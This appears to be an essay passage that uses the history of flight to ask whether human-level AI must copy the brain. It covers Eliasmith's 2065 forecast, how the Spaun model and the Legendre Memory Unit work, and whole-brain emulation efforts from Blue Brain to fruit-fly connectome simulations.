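Other inventors had strong engines and failed. In 1894 Hiram Maxim built a four-ton machine with two 150-horsepower steam engines, giving it roughly twice the Wright Flyer's power for its weight. It rose a few feet and collapsed, according to Warren. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine with the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The crashes are limited evidence that a strong engine was not enough, because the Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* records that the aircraft fouled its launcher both times. But Langley also had no reliable means of control. In an address quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright said that engines were already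 light and powerful enough, and that only balance and steering remained.

Kokotajlo replies that insight determined who flew first, but the quality of engines determined the decade in which it happened. This is consistent with the record, since flight came within about ten years of Maxim's attempt. But the record is stronger evidence for the earliest possible date than for the likely one, because nobody could fly before engines were good enough, and the wait after that depended on how long people took to work out how to control an aircraft.

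Isenthal's 1911 preface, which the Otto Lilienthal Museum reproduces, supports Kokotajlo's further claim that brute force can replace elegance. Isenthal complained that designers were using motors of 26 to 200 horsepower to carry one or two men, and that without such engines they would have had to learn from birds how to save energy. Designers still had not needed to use flapping wings a century later.

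### Where intelligence may differ from flight

Flight has an obvious test of success, because everyone can see whether a machine stays in the air. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) uses the flight analogy but points out that well-understood physical laws govern flight, while intelligence depends on goals, values and context.

The difference in theory between early aviation and AI is smaller than it looks, because the Wrights flew with tables of measurements and no complete explanation of lift, and AI developers also have plenty of measurements. A more serious difference is that lift on a small model wing was a good guide to lift on a full-sized one, whereas a high test score is a much less reliable guide to how well an AI will do a job. There is also no agreed threshold for human-level intelligence, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed.

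The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes the analogy on other grounds. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II*, he points out that aircraft still cannot do everything birds do. Nobody can fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and machines that can take off almost anywhere are large and very noisy. He adds that designers have gone back to birds for ideas such as winglets, the upturned tips on the wings of many jets.

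Aircraft cannot perch like birds, but their designers wanted to carry people fast and far, and aircraft do that better than a more birdlike machine would. How many human abilities an AI system can leave out similarly depends on its goal. A machine built for most office work could lack many of them, but one meant to do everything people can do would need them all, including the ability to physically care for a frail person at home, which is one of Brooks's proposed tests. Engineers may still have much to learn from people about the abilities machines lack. Brooks accepts that a machine need not do everything the way humans do.

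Brooks also thinks AI has much further to go. The Wrights' predecessors mostly lacked one thing, control, but he believes AI lacks "at least a hundred such things". He gives no count to support the figure. Even if it is right, AI may not need a hundred separate breakthroughs, because one general method of learning might supply many of the missing things. The history of aircraft cannot show whether deep learning is such a method.

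Brooks's most vivid objection accepts the comparison with flight and extends it. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible, and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of better aircraft would never get there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles. Nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI. If the Earth were twice as wide, Brooks says, chemical rockets would probably be too weak to put people into orbit.

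This analogy shows well how steady progress can still end far from a goal, but it assumes that present methods cannot reach the goal. Brooks admits that he held that belief before looking for an analogy to fit it. An aeroplane cannot reach the Moon because its wings and propellers need air, but nobody has identified a comparable limit for machine learning. An aeroplane that climbs higher also covers no meaningful share of the distance to the Moon, whereas AI systems have matched people at one ability after another. Brooks could still be right if the last few abilities need something new, such as a different way of forming memories. Even then the wait need not be long, since people landed on the Moon only 66 years after the Wrights' first flight.

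### The principles and dates that flight leaves open

The history of flight is a single example, but it is enough to refute the general claim that a machine must copy a natural mechanism to match what it does. Flight may be unusual, however, so it cannot establish that intelligence is as easy to separate from biology. Kokotajlo wanted a wider study of inventions with natural counterparts to find out whether flight was typical. Lienhard, by contrast, listed submarines that swim like fish and computers that think like humans among the machines that engineers had failed to build, because nature's methods were still too complex to copy.

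The analogy also doesn't identify which features of the brain are principles. LeCun asked what the "equivalent of aerodynamics" would be for intelligence, and left the question open. The slight twist of a buzzard's wing tips turned out to matter more to flight than flapping did. Before 1900, the twist looked like a detail, and flapping looked essential because it was the most conspicuous thing birds did. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs engineers* argues that wing shape and control surfaces, both of which owed much to birds, were more fundamental to aircraft than propulsion. This history could support Hassabis, who would take a few principles from the brain, or Zador, who would take much more of its structure. It doesn't show whether the timing of a neuron's pulses is a principle or a detail.

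Flight is also a poor guide to when an invention will arrive. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* recounts that in October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The editorial, which the forum user AernaLingus quotes, supposed that evolution might need 1,000 to 10,000 years to make a bird fly well, and gave engineers a thousand times as long. The Wrights flew less than ten weeks later. Even Wilbur Wright had predicted in 1901, after disappointing glider tests, that people would fly some day, but not in his lifetime.

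## Eliasmith's fifty-year forecast and the Spaun brain model

Eliasmith also cites flight as an example of engineers matching nature without fully understanding it. In his 2015 essay, he forecasts that by around 2065 machines will have the intelligence and physical ability of an average person, or greater ability if people want it. They would be built from principles of brain function and run on neuromorphic chips. Most forecasters argue only from trends, but Eliasmith also had Spaun, a simulated brain from his laboratory at the University of Waterloo that takes in images of numerals and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

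### The case for 2065

Eliasmith based the forecast on better models of the brain, new chips to run them and unusually large budgets, including a billion euros for the European Union's Human Brain Project. He also noted that critics had been right about the weaknesses of earlier approaches to AI. Early programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules struggled with perception, and the neural networks that followed struggled with planning and grammar. By 2015 critics of machine learning were saying that large amounts of data would not solve the problems that brains solve, and Eliasmith thought they were probably right too. He was therefore "not convinced" that backpropagation on a large enough scale would produce sophisticated thinking.

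His remedy was to combine all these approaches with control theory, the mathematics of how to steer systems such as limbs and vehicles. With that combination, he saw no major conceptual obstacle to building a machine as flexible and robust as an animal. This part of his argument is weak, because enthusiasts for the earlier approaches had not foreseen the obstacles they would face either.

Eliasmith's timeline has five stages. For each, he estimated how many neurons conventional and neuromorphic computers would be able to simulate in real time, and listed the abilities he expected.

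| Stage | Language and thinking | Perception and movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understands simple language | Recognises uncluttered sights and sounds; moves slowly but reliably |
| 2 | Has a shallow grasp of grammar and meaning; learns tasks of a few steps | Finds its way in the open world; moves one limb quickly |
| 3 | Uses literal language like a child of four or five; learns tasks of many steps | Perceives almost as well as a person |
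| 4 | Solves basic problems; adapts easily to specialised tasks | Navigates anywhere; beats people at most gross manual tasks |
| 5 | Uses nuanced language; has an above-average IQ | Perceives better than a person; matches human agility with its whole body |

Eliasmith assumed that the hardware's capacity would double every 18 months, which is about a tenfold increase every five years. Stanford University's Neurogrid chip had already simulated up to a million (10⁶) neurons, and a human brain has about 10¹¹. At that rate, closing the gap of five powers of ten would take 25 years, until about 2040.

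That leaves another 25 years before 2065, in which hardware could improve a further hundred thousandfold. Eliasmith had reason to want the extra time, because real neurons do more computation than simulated ones, and he thought the most fragile part of his prediction was the assumption that researchers would solve hard problems of algorithms and integration.

Conventional computers had further to go. Spaun has 2.5 million neurons, one forty-thousandth as many as the brain, and according to SciTechDaily it took hours to simulate one second of activity. If that means one to three hours, a conventional machine would need to be between 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸ times faster to simulate a whole brain in real time. At Eliasmith's rate, that would happen in the mid-2050s, just over 40 years after Spaun's publication in 2012. If capacity doubles only every two and a half years, the rate at which Cotra assumed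 the price of computing would halve, it would take until the early 2080s.

Eliasmith expected power to be a problem before then. He thought conventional computers could reach the necessary scale but would use an unaffordable amount of electricity. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Chris Eliasmith*, he said his team had taken the power a graphics chip needs to simulate 100,000 neurons, scaled it up to a whole brain, and arrived at gigawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. He said neuromorphic chips could do the same work with tens to hundreds of times less power. Even a hundredfold saving on one gigawatt leaves ten megawatts, enough to power half a million brains, so the new chips would also have to improve a great deal.

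### How Spaun stores a number in neurons

Spaun's neurons communicate in brief pulses, so the model has to represent every number as a pattern of firing. The laboratory creates these patterns with the Neural Engineering Framework, which Eliasmith developed with the neuroscientist Charles Anderson. According to a University of Waterloo summary, the framework's core steps are to specify how each neuron responds, define how the values in different parts of the model relate, and find the connection weights that produce those relationships.

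Suppose two neurons represent a number *x* between −1 and 1. One fires 50 + 50*x* times a second and the other 50 − 50*x* times. When *x* is 0.4, they fire 70 and 30 times. To recover the number, multiply the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then add the results: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Most neurons respond less tidily than this, so the framework uses many of them for each number. In general

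*x* ≈ *d*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *d*₂*a*₂(*x*) + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ(*x*)

where *a*₁(*x*) is the first neuron's firing rate and *d*₁ is its multiplier. A computer chooses the multipliers that make the average squared error as small as possible.

Changing the multipliers produces a different quantity from the same firing rates. Multipliers of 0.02 and −0.02 give 2*x*, and a larger group of neurons can also produce curved functions such as *x*². The weight of a connection is the sending neuron's multiplier times the receiving neuron's sensitivity to the result. A group that feeds its output back to itself can hold a value after the input stops, which gives the model a working memory. The builder can calculate most of the weights directly from a description of what the circuit should do, rather than finding them through many small corrections, as backpropagation does.

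### How vectors hold a list in order

One number is not enough to represent a digit, a position or a task, so Spaun uses vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Adding the vectors for 0, 1 and 5 would record which digits were in a list but lose their order. Spaun therefore binds each digit to its position first, using an operation called circular convolution. For two vectors of length two it works like this:

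(1, 2) ⊛ (3, 4) = (1×3 + 2×4, 1×4 + 2×3) = (11, 10)

The result is as long as each of the originals, so Spaun can bind it again or add it to other vectors without needing more neurons. The memory of the list 0, 1, 5 is

memory = (first ⊛ zero) + (second ⊛ one) + (third ⊛ five)

To find the second digit, Spaun binds this memory to an approximate inverse of "second". The middle term becomes something close to "one", the other two become noise, and the model chooses the known digit nearest to the result. Every extra item adds noise, so Spaun makes mistakes on long lists, as people do.

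### What Spaun can do

A University of Waterloo poster gives examples of Spaun's tasks. In one, it has to write the second number in the list 0 1 5 8 7 3. The others are copying a digit's appearance, recognising digits, learning which option brings a reward, repeating a list, counting, and two kinds of pattern completion.

For the counting task the model might receive the symbols A, 4, 3, 5 and a question mark, which mean "task four: starting from 3, count 5". A deep network turns each image into a vector. This network makes up less than 10% of the model, according to Futurism's *Chris Eliasmith Talks Reverse Engineering the Brain*. Another module imitates the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. As Eliasmith told Popular Science for *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*, this module moves information from one part of the simulated cortex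 to another, then works out the best thing to do next. It sends the 3 to memory, adds one, puts the result back, and repeats until it has added one five times. Then it sends the answer to the motor module, and the arm writes an 8.

The same network does every task. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012) reported in *Spaun* that an earlier version, with 2.3 million neurons, could do six tasks in any order without rewiring.

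The most interesting task is probably "rapid variable creation". Spaun is given two examples, 0014 becoming 14 and 0094 becoming 94, and must work out what 0074 becomes. Roughly, it calculates a vector that turns each example into its answer, averages these vectors and applies the average to the new number. Stanford University's *Neuromorphics* describes a trial in which Spaun correctly inferred the pattern, and calls this kind of induction central to human cognition. Spaun has no stored rule for dropping the first two digits, so it must infer the rule from the examples, but its builders designed the circuit that looks for such rules. SciTechDaily notes that Spaun cannot learn completely new tasks or handle anything beyond the ten numerals and a few symbols. The result is good evidence that spiking neurons can carry out a step of abstract reasoning, but weak evidence that a larger Spaun would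 have general intelligence.

Spaun is also useful for studying the brain. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers destroyed its simulated neurons at the rate people lose real ones with age, and saw the same decline in mental performance.

### Detail without behaviour

Larger simulations than Spaun existed at the time. Eliasmith reports that IBM had tested a chip design by simulating up to 500 billion neurons, five times as many as a human brain has. A researcher on the Human Brain Project wrote in Middlesex University's *Not Ready for Real Neural Nets* that the project's hardware could simulate 500 million simple neurons in real time, but "we don't really know how to take advantage of that". Given these examples, it is hard to read Eliasmith's timeline as a claim that simulating more neurons is enough to produce new abilities. The neuron counts can only show when hardware would stop being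 the obstacle.

In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014), Eliasmith and his colleague Oliver Trujillo argued that large models are likely to be worth building only if researchers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary how much detail they include. If a simulation reproduces the electrical activity of a million cells but produces no behaviour, nobody can tell which of its details matter.

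The interviewer for Voices in AI tested this view with the nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers had tried for years to build a digital version without success. Eliasmith answered that the researchers knew which neurons connect but not how strongly, and that they had not recreated the worm's surroundings. He added that engineers can already build robots that behave in many of the ways a worm does, but the interviewer objected that such robots have nothing to do with how the worm does it. That objection is fair if the aim is to explain worms, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but it matters much less if the aim is to build a capable machine. Eliasmith told Futurism that copying an individual brain is enormously harder than discovering the principles that guide complex behaviour, and that only the second is probably inevitable.

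### Hill's objection and Eliasmith's reply

Daniela Hill's *Future Games*, a commentary in the same collection as Eliasmith's essay, asks what happens if readers treat his forecast as a formal argument. Hill accepts that he did not intend it as one. She uses *T* for "we have developed sophisticated technological equipment", *B* for "we have developed biologically-inspired hardware" and *M* for "we can build brain-like models" for use in artificial agents. Her reconstruction is:

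1. It is not the case that if *T*, then *M*.
2. If *M*, then *T* and *B*.
3. Therefore, if *T* and *B*, then *M*.

The second line makes technology and biology necessary for a brain-like model, and the third makes them sufficient. Hill calls the argument invalid and circular. She is right that it is invalid, because if *T* and *B* are true and *M* is false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. But it is not circular, because the conclusion is not among the premises. In his reply, *Mind Games*, Eliasmith points out that she describes a different fallacy from the one she names.

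The reconstruction is also unfair to the essay. Eliasmith gives separate reasons for thinking that technology and biology will be enough, and never argues that they must be enough because they are necessary. Hill also changes the second ingredient. Her prose correctly describes it as the discovery of how the brain works, but her *B* refers to hardware, although the section she is analysing is mainly about theory.

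Eliasmith offers a valid version instead. His first premise is that researchers can build a minded agent if they have a good theory and the technology to implement it. His second is that they have a good and improving theory and will have the technology within fifty years. It follows that they will be able to build one. The whole dispute is then about the premises. If "good theory" means one that is good enough to build a mind, the first premise is almost true by definition, and the second assumes what Hill doubts. Eliasmith says that most of his essay tries to make the premises plausible, and that it offers likely conclusions rather than proof. That is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but the uncertainties compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each of three independent claims, that the theory is good, that the technology will arrive and that the two together are enough, should be only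 51% sure that all three are true.

Hill also argues that the essay relies too much on behaviour. Eliasmith declined to define a mind and expected people to recognise one when they met it. Hill replies that these people might be having a "social hallucination", and that a real mind may also need emotions, awareness of its own body or a first-person perspective. She compares his approach to analytical behaviourism, which she considers a failed philosophical programme.

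The comparison goes too far, because Eliasmith's essay says that people will judge minds partly by theory and by similarity to familiar cases, and much of his research concerns what happens inside the system. In his reply, he agrees that there could be much more to having a mind than behaviour, and he distinguishes how people will judge machines from what a mind is. Hill's criticism still limits what the forecast can show. Even if a machine reached every ability in Eliasmith's fifth stage, that might not settle whether it has experiences, so his date is best read as a forecast of ability.

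### The forecast in 2026

Only 11 of the fifty years have passed, but the stages have come out of order. AI systems use nuanced language and solve open problems in mathematics, which puts them at or beyond the fifth stage in language and thinking. Robots still cannot reliably do a household's laundry, so the manual skills of the fourth stage are missing. Hill came closer to predicting this pattern. She expected complete minds to arrive after "fragmented minds", which would have only some human abilities but be strikingly better than people at those.

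Eliasmith's doubt about backpropagation has held up badly for language and reasoning. The leading models learned both through backpropagation, without simulated basal ganglia or the control theory he thought important. His doubt looks more justified for AI that controls a physical body and for learning over time. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) lists limited long-term learning and disappointing real-world performance among AI's persistent problems.

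Conventional chips could run these models despite the power barrier, largely because developers never tried to simulate a brain's worth of spiking neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith said he typically updates his simulations every millisecond, and that calculating the input from connections takes thousands of times more work than updating the neurons. Artificial networks avoid much of this work because they do not track individual spikes over time. Eliasmith could still be right about robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

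His own dates have varied. He told Voices in AI that he would count something like Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as AGI, and put it "in the hundred-year range". That is later than 2065, but matching Data is harder than matching an average person. After large language models appeared, he wrote in GESDA's *Artificial Cognition* that they were a real step towards human-level machines. He expected them and their extensions to pass the Turing test easily within five years. He still thought going further would probably require ideas from brain models, such as using a structure like Spaun's basal ganglia to coordinate specialised networks.

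### From Spaun to the Legendre Memory Unit

Spaun grew slowly. By 2018 it had about 6 million neurons and 20 billion connections, according to GESDA. Doubling every 18 months from 2012 would have given it 40 million neurons by then. It actually grew at a rate of one doubling every four and three-quarter years, and at that pace a model would not have as many neurons as a human brain until about 2085. The laboratory was adding abilities rather than maximising neurons, so Spaun's growth is weak evidence about hardware, but it does suggest how long it takes to design a brain model part by part.

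Eliasmith's company, Applied Brain Research, moved towards smaller products. MaRS's *Chris Eliasmith* describes the company as a developer of chips that process speech, language and other signals with very little power.

The group's Legendre Memory Unit (LMU), from 2019, has spread more widely among AI researchers than Spaun's design. It addresses the difficulty of retaining earlier information in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *Photometric Redshifts Probability Density Estimation from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), which applies the LMU to astronomy, explains that the simplest recurrent networks lose this information after a few steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) improves on them with gates that learn what to keep, but it too can struggle when the input is almost continuous.

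The LMU keeps a compressed copy of everything that arrived within a fixed window, such as the last second. It does this with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves in which the first is flat, the second is a straight slope, the third has one bend, and so on. Any reasonably smooth signal is close to a weighted sum of these curves, so the unit only has to store the weights. Three numbers capture the signal's average level, its trend and its main bend, and more numbers capture finer detail. As each new input *u* arrives, the stored numbers *m* change according to

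*m*′(*t*) = **A***m*(*t*) + **B***u*(*t*)

where *m*′ is the rate of change, and **A** and **B** are fixed tables of numbers that follow from the mathematics of the curves. A second, nonlinear part of the unit learns to use this memory.

*Hardware Aware Training for Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2020), by the unit's developers, summarises the first tests. On a task that required remembering a changing signal, the LMU made errors a million times smaller than an LSTM's across a hundred times as many steps, with 500 adjustable numbers instead of 41,000. The developers admit that this is not very surprising, because they designed the unit for that job. A fairer test was a standard benchmark that feeds a network the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in scrambled order. The LMU recognised 97.15–98.49% of the digits, compared with 89.86% for the LSTM and 96.1% for the best earlier recurrent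 network.

The memory equation is linear, so a computer can calculate the memory's state at all steps in parallel instead of one after another. *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021), which Eliasmith co-wrote, uses this to speed up training. Other researchers have since built on the LMU. *LMUFormer* (2024) presents a spiking model, and *Parallel Delayed Memory Units for Enhanced Temporal Modeling* (2025) analyses medical signals and animal sounds. *Algorithm-hardware co-design of neuromorphic networks with dual memory pathways* (2025) uses a similar unit as the slower of two memories.

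The LMU supports Eliasmith's view that engineers can take principles from brain research without copying the details. A group that models brains developed it, but it works with or without spiking neurons, and backpropagation can train the parts that learn in ordinary networks. It also suggests a smaller role for biology than his forecast did, because the unit's advantage comes from a mathematical result about compressing signals that would hold even if no brain used it.

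## Projects that copy brains in detail

Eliasmith's group looks for principles in the brain and leaves out most of the details. Other researchers copy the details and expect the right behaviour to follow, whether or not anyone understands why. In Marr's terms, they reproduce the implementation and expect it to carry out the computation. The most ambitious version of this approach is whole-brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does.

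### The case for copying

In 2007 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on what emulating a brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They argue that engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence, but would need a database of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If thinking depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm, for example, an accurate model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders didn't know about it.

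The plan has three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. **Translation.** Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses. People then correct its mistakes, which they call proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, to which modellers add estimates of how each part behaves.
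3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model, ideally inside a simulated body with surroundings to react to.

An emulation has to produce the same behavior as the original brain through the same internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

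Sandberg and Bostrom saw brain emulation's well-defined goal as an advantage over ordinary AI research, since researchers can measure how much of a brain they have scanned. They conceded that emulation still requires some understanding of the brain, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

### How much detail is enough

The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail below which modellers can simplify. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because only the ones and zeros affect what the software does. Nobody can simplify a turbulent fluid this way, because its tiny eddies change the large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation may be infeasible.

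Most workshop participants expected the right level to be one of the three in the table. The table also gives the years when a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time. The earlier years come from extending the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones from extending the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model includes | FLOP/s | Memory | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
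| Spiking network | Every connection, and when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 terabytes | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the currents in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10²² | 10,000 terabytes | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in every compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million terabytes | 2044–2087 |

Even the model in the first row requires a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵. Carlsmith counted the pulses that cross synapses, whereas this model updates every connection a thousand times a second whether or not a pulse arrives.

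Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrophysiology level is detailed enough. On the slower trend, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which moves the estimate from 2068 to about 2049. These dates, like Moravec's, are for the hardware alone. They expected computers to improve regardless of work on emulation, but thought that scanning whole brains and working out what each part does would need dedicated support.

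### Markram, Modha and the cat

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed model of rodent cortex, the brain's outer layer. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years.

That November, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion synapses, which the team described as the scale of a cat's cortex. Markram wrote to IBM and called the announcement a hoax. The neurons in Modha's simulation were single points that added up their inputs and fired, while Markram's had branches divided into hundreds of compartments with their own ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane.

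By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, an electrophysiological model needs about 10,000 times as much computation as a spiking network of the same size, so a machine that could run 1.6 billion simple neurons could run only about 160,000 detailed ones at the same speed. "Cat-scale" described only the size of Modha's network. His team based the wiring on general patterns in mammalian cortex, not on a map of any cat's brain.

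Markram was right that the neuron count was misleading, but he had not shown that his extra detail was necessary. Neither simulation produced any behaviour, so Eliasmith and Trujillo's criticism of large brain models applied to both.

Neuron counts are just as misleading for today's much larger models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans that cannot show single cells. They gave it 48 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest estimate for a person.

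### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project produced

In 2015 Markram and a large team published a simulation in *Cell* of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. When the team changed the simulated calcium level, the network switched between firing in unison and firing irregularly. The simulation also reproduced the results of several experiments that the team had not used to tune it.

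This was good evidence that general facts about cells can predict general patterns of activity. But nobody had mapped the connections in that piece of cortex, so the team had to infer them. They placed model neurons in the simulated tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the numbers matched those in real tissue. Markram's simulation had the same weakness as Modha's, since neither copied the wiring of a particular brain.

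Zanichelli and colleagues report that a newer version, published in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, with connections inferred in much the same way. Its builders also filled gaps with data from mice, adult rats and other parts of the cortex. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. A model can also match the recordings with the wrong mechanism, because different combinations of cell properties can produce the same overall activity.

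Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 for ten years of funding. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that criticised the project's narrow focus and management, and threatened a boycott. About 800 people eventually signed it. They objected, among other things, that the project's leaders had dropped research on cognition from its core programme. Without that research, the project would have had little chance of learning which biological details matter for thought.

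The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and moved towards building shared tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. By then it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, thousands of papers and some medical applications, such as computer models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. It had not produced a simulated human brain. Markram's ten-year forecast had failed, but the project is weaker evidence against emulation itself, because it never had a human connectome to copy.

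### Why a complete map did not produce a working worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the connectome, or map of neural connections, of the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They spent about 15 years tracing its roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

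Eliasmith's explanation, that researchers knew which neurons connect but not how strongly, accounts for much of the problem. To measure how a worm's neuron responds to current, researchers must dissect and immobilise the animal, then record from one cell or a few at a time. They have done this for only a small part of the nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to borrow many values from other species. Its simulated worm could crawl, but information flowed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to what it touched.

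A second reason is that many signals do not follow the wiring. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the connectome would predict, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Other researchers have identified 461 pairings between these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and the receptors that detect them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

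The original map also combined data from several animals. Up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. This variation is a serious problem for copying a particular worm, but it matters less for modeling a typical one. Both worms can crawl and feed, so much of the exact wiring may be unimportant.

Better recordings have helped these projects. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm simulation, a model of 136 neurons controls a body with 96 muscles, which senses its surroundings and zigzags towards a chemical. The simulation's builders checked five of the model neurons against direct electrical recordings, then adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

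Other researchers left out the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks predicted the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take data from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a lot of data for an animal with 302 neurons, which suggests that the copied wiring is valuable even though it is incomplete.

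### The fly connectome and its first tests

The fruit fly has been a better test of copying. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced most of the cells, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the tracing.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in the simplest way they could. Every neuron follows the same rule: it adds up incoming pulses, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i* is

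strength = *W* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, which comes from the map. The sign *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the chemical each neuron releases, and the researchers worked out the sign from that. *W* is a single number for the entire brain, and the only one they fitted. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum rate.

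They then tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning by activating or silencing neurons in the simulation and comparing the effects with experiments on real flies. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. This is strong evidence that the wiring carries useful information, because nobody could fit 164 results by adjusting one number.

The test favoured the model, however, because both behaviours were already well understood and depend on fairly direct routes from senses to muscles. The simulated neurons are silent until someone activates them, unlike those of a living fly. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most of the slower effects of brain chemicals. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

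Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined copying with machine learning. They took the wiring of a small region of the fly's visual system and repeated it across 721 columns to make a network of about 45,000 neurons. They then trained the unknown cell properties and connection strengths until the network could detect movement in film clips. Neurons in the trained network responded to the same features as their counterparts in real flies. The match depended heavily on having the right wiring and on correctly setting each connection to excite or inhibit.

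### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons, and the virtual fly can walk, turn and groom its antennae. It can't form memories, because its connections never change. Nexithon says the virtual fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure for a simulated brain without a body, so it probably does not measure how well the virtual fly moves.

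A more complete map followed on 3 September, when researchers at the Janelia research campus, Cambridge University and Google published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system in *Cell*. It covers 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands from the brain to the legs and wings. The work took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Two days after publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student who worked with GPT-6 Astra, showed a simulated fly, based on the map, flying in the video game Minecraft.

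Similar videos soon showed fly brains playing other games and controlling robots. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most did not show a complete loop from sensing to moving. In one, a fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said the system had learned a single track and could not play others. The system also made little use of what the fly saw. In other projects, programmers had added a trained controller so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered.

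*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading such demonstrations can be. Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a copied brain is producing it. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and retrain the network. If the fly still walked, the walking would be due to the network rather than the worm's connectome.

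| Model | Taken from animals | Fitted, assumed or added |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2024 | Neuron shapes, cell types and densities | The connections between neurons |
| BAAIWorm | Wiring and shapes of 136 neurons | Connection strengths, adjusted to match recordings |
| Shiu's fly brain | Wiring of about 127,400 neurons | One overall strength; identical cell properties |
| Lappalainen's visual system | Wiring of a small region | Repetition across columns; trained cell properties and strengths |
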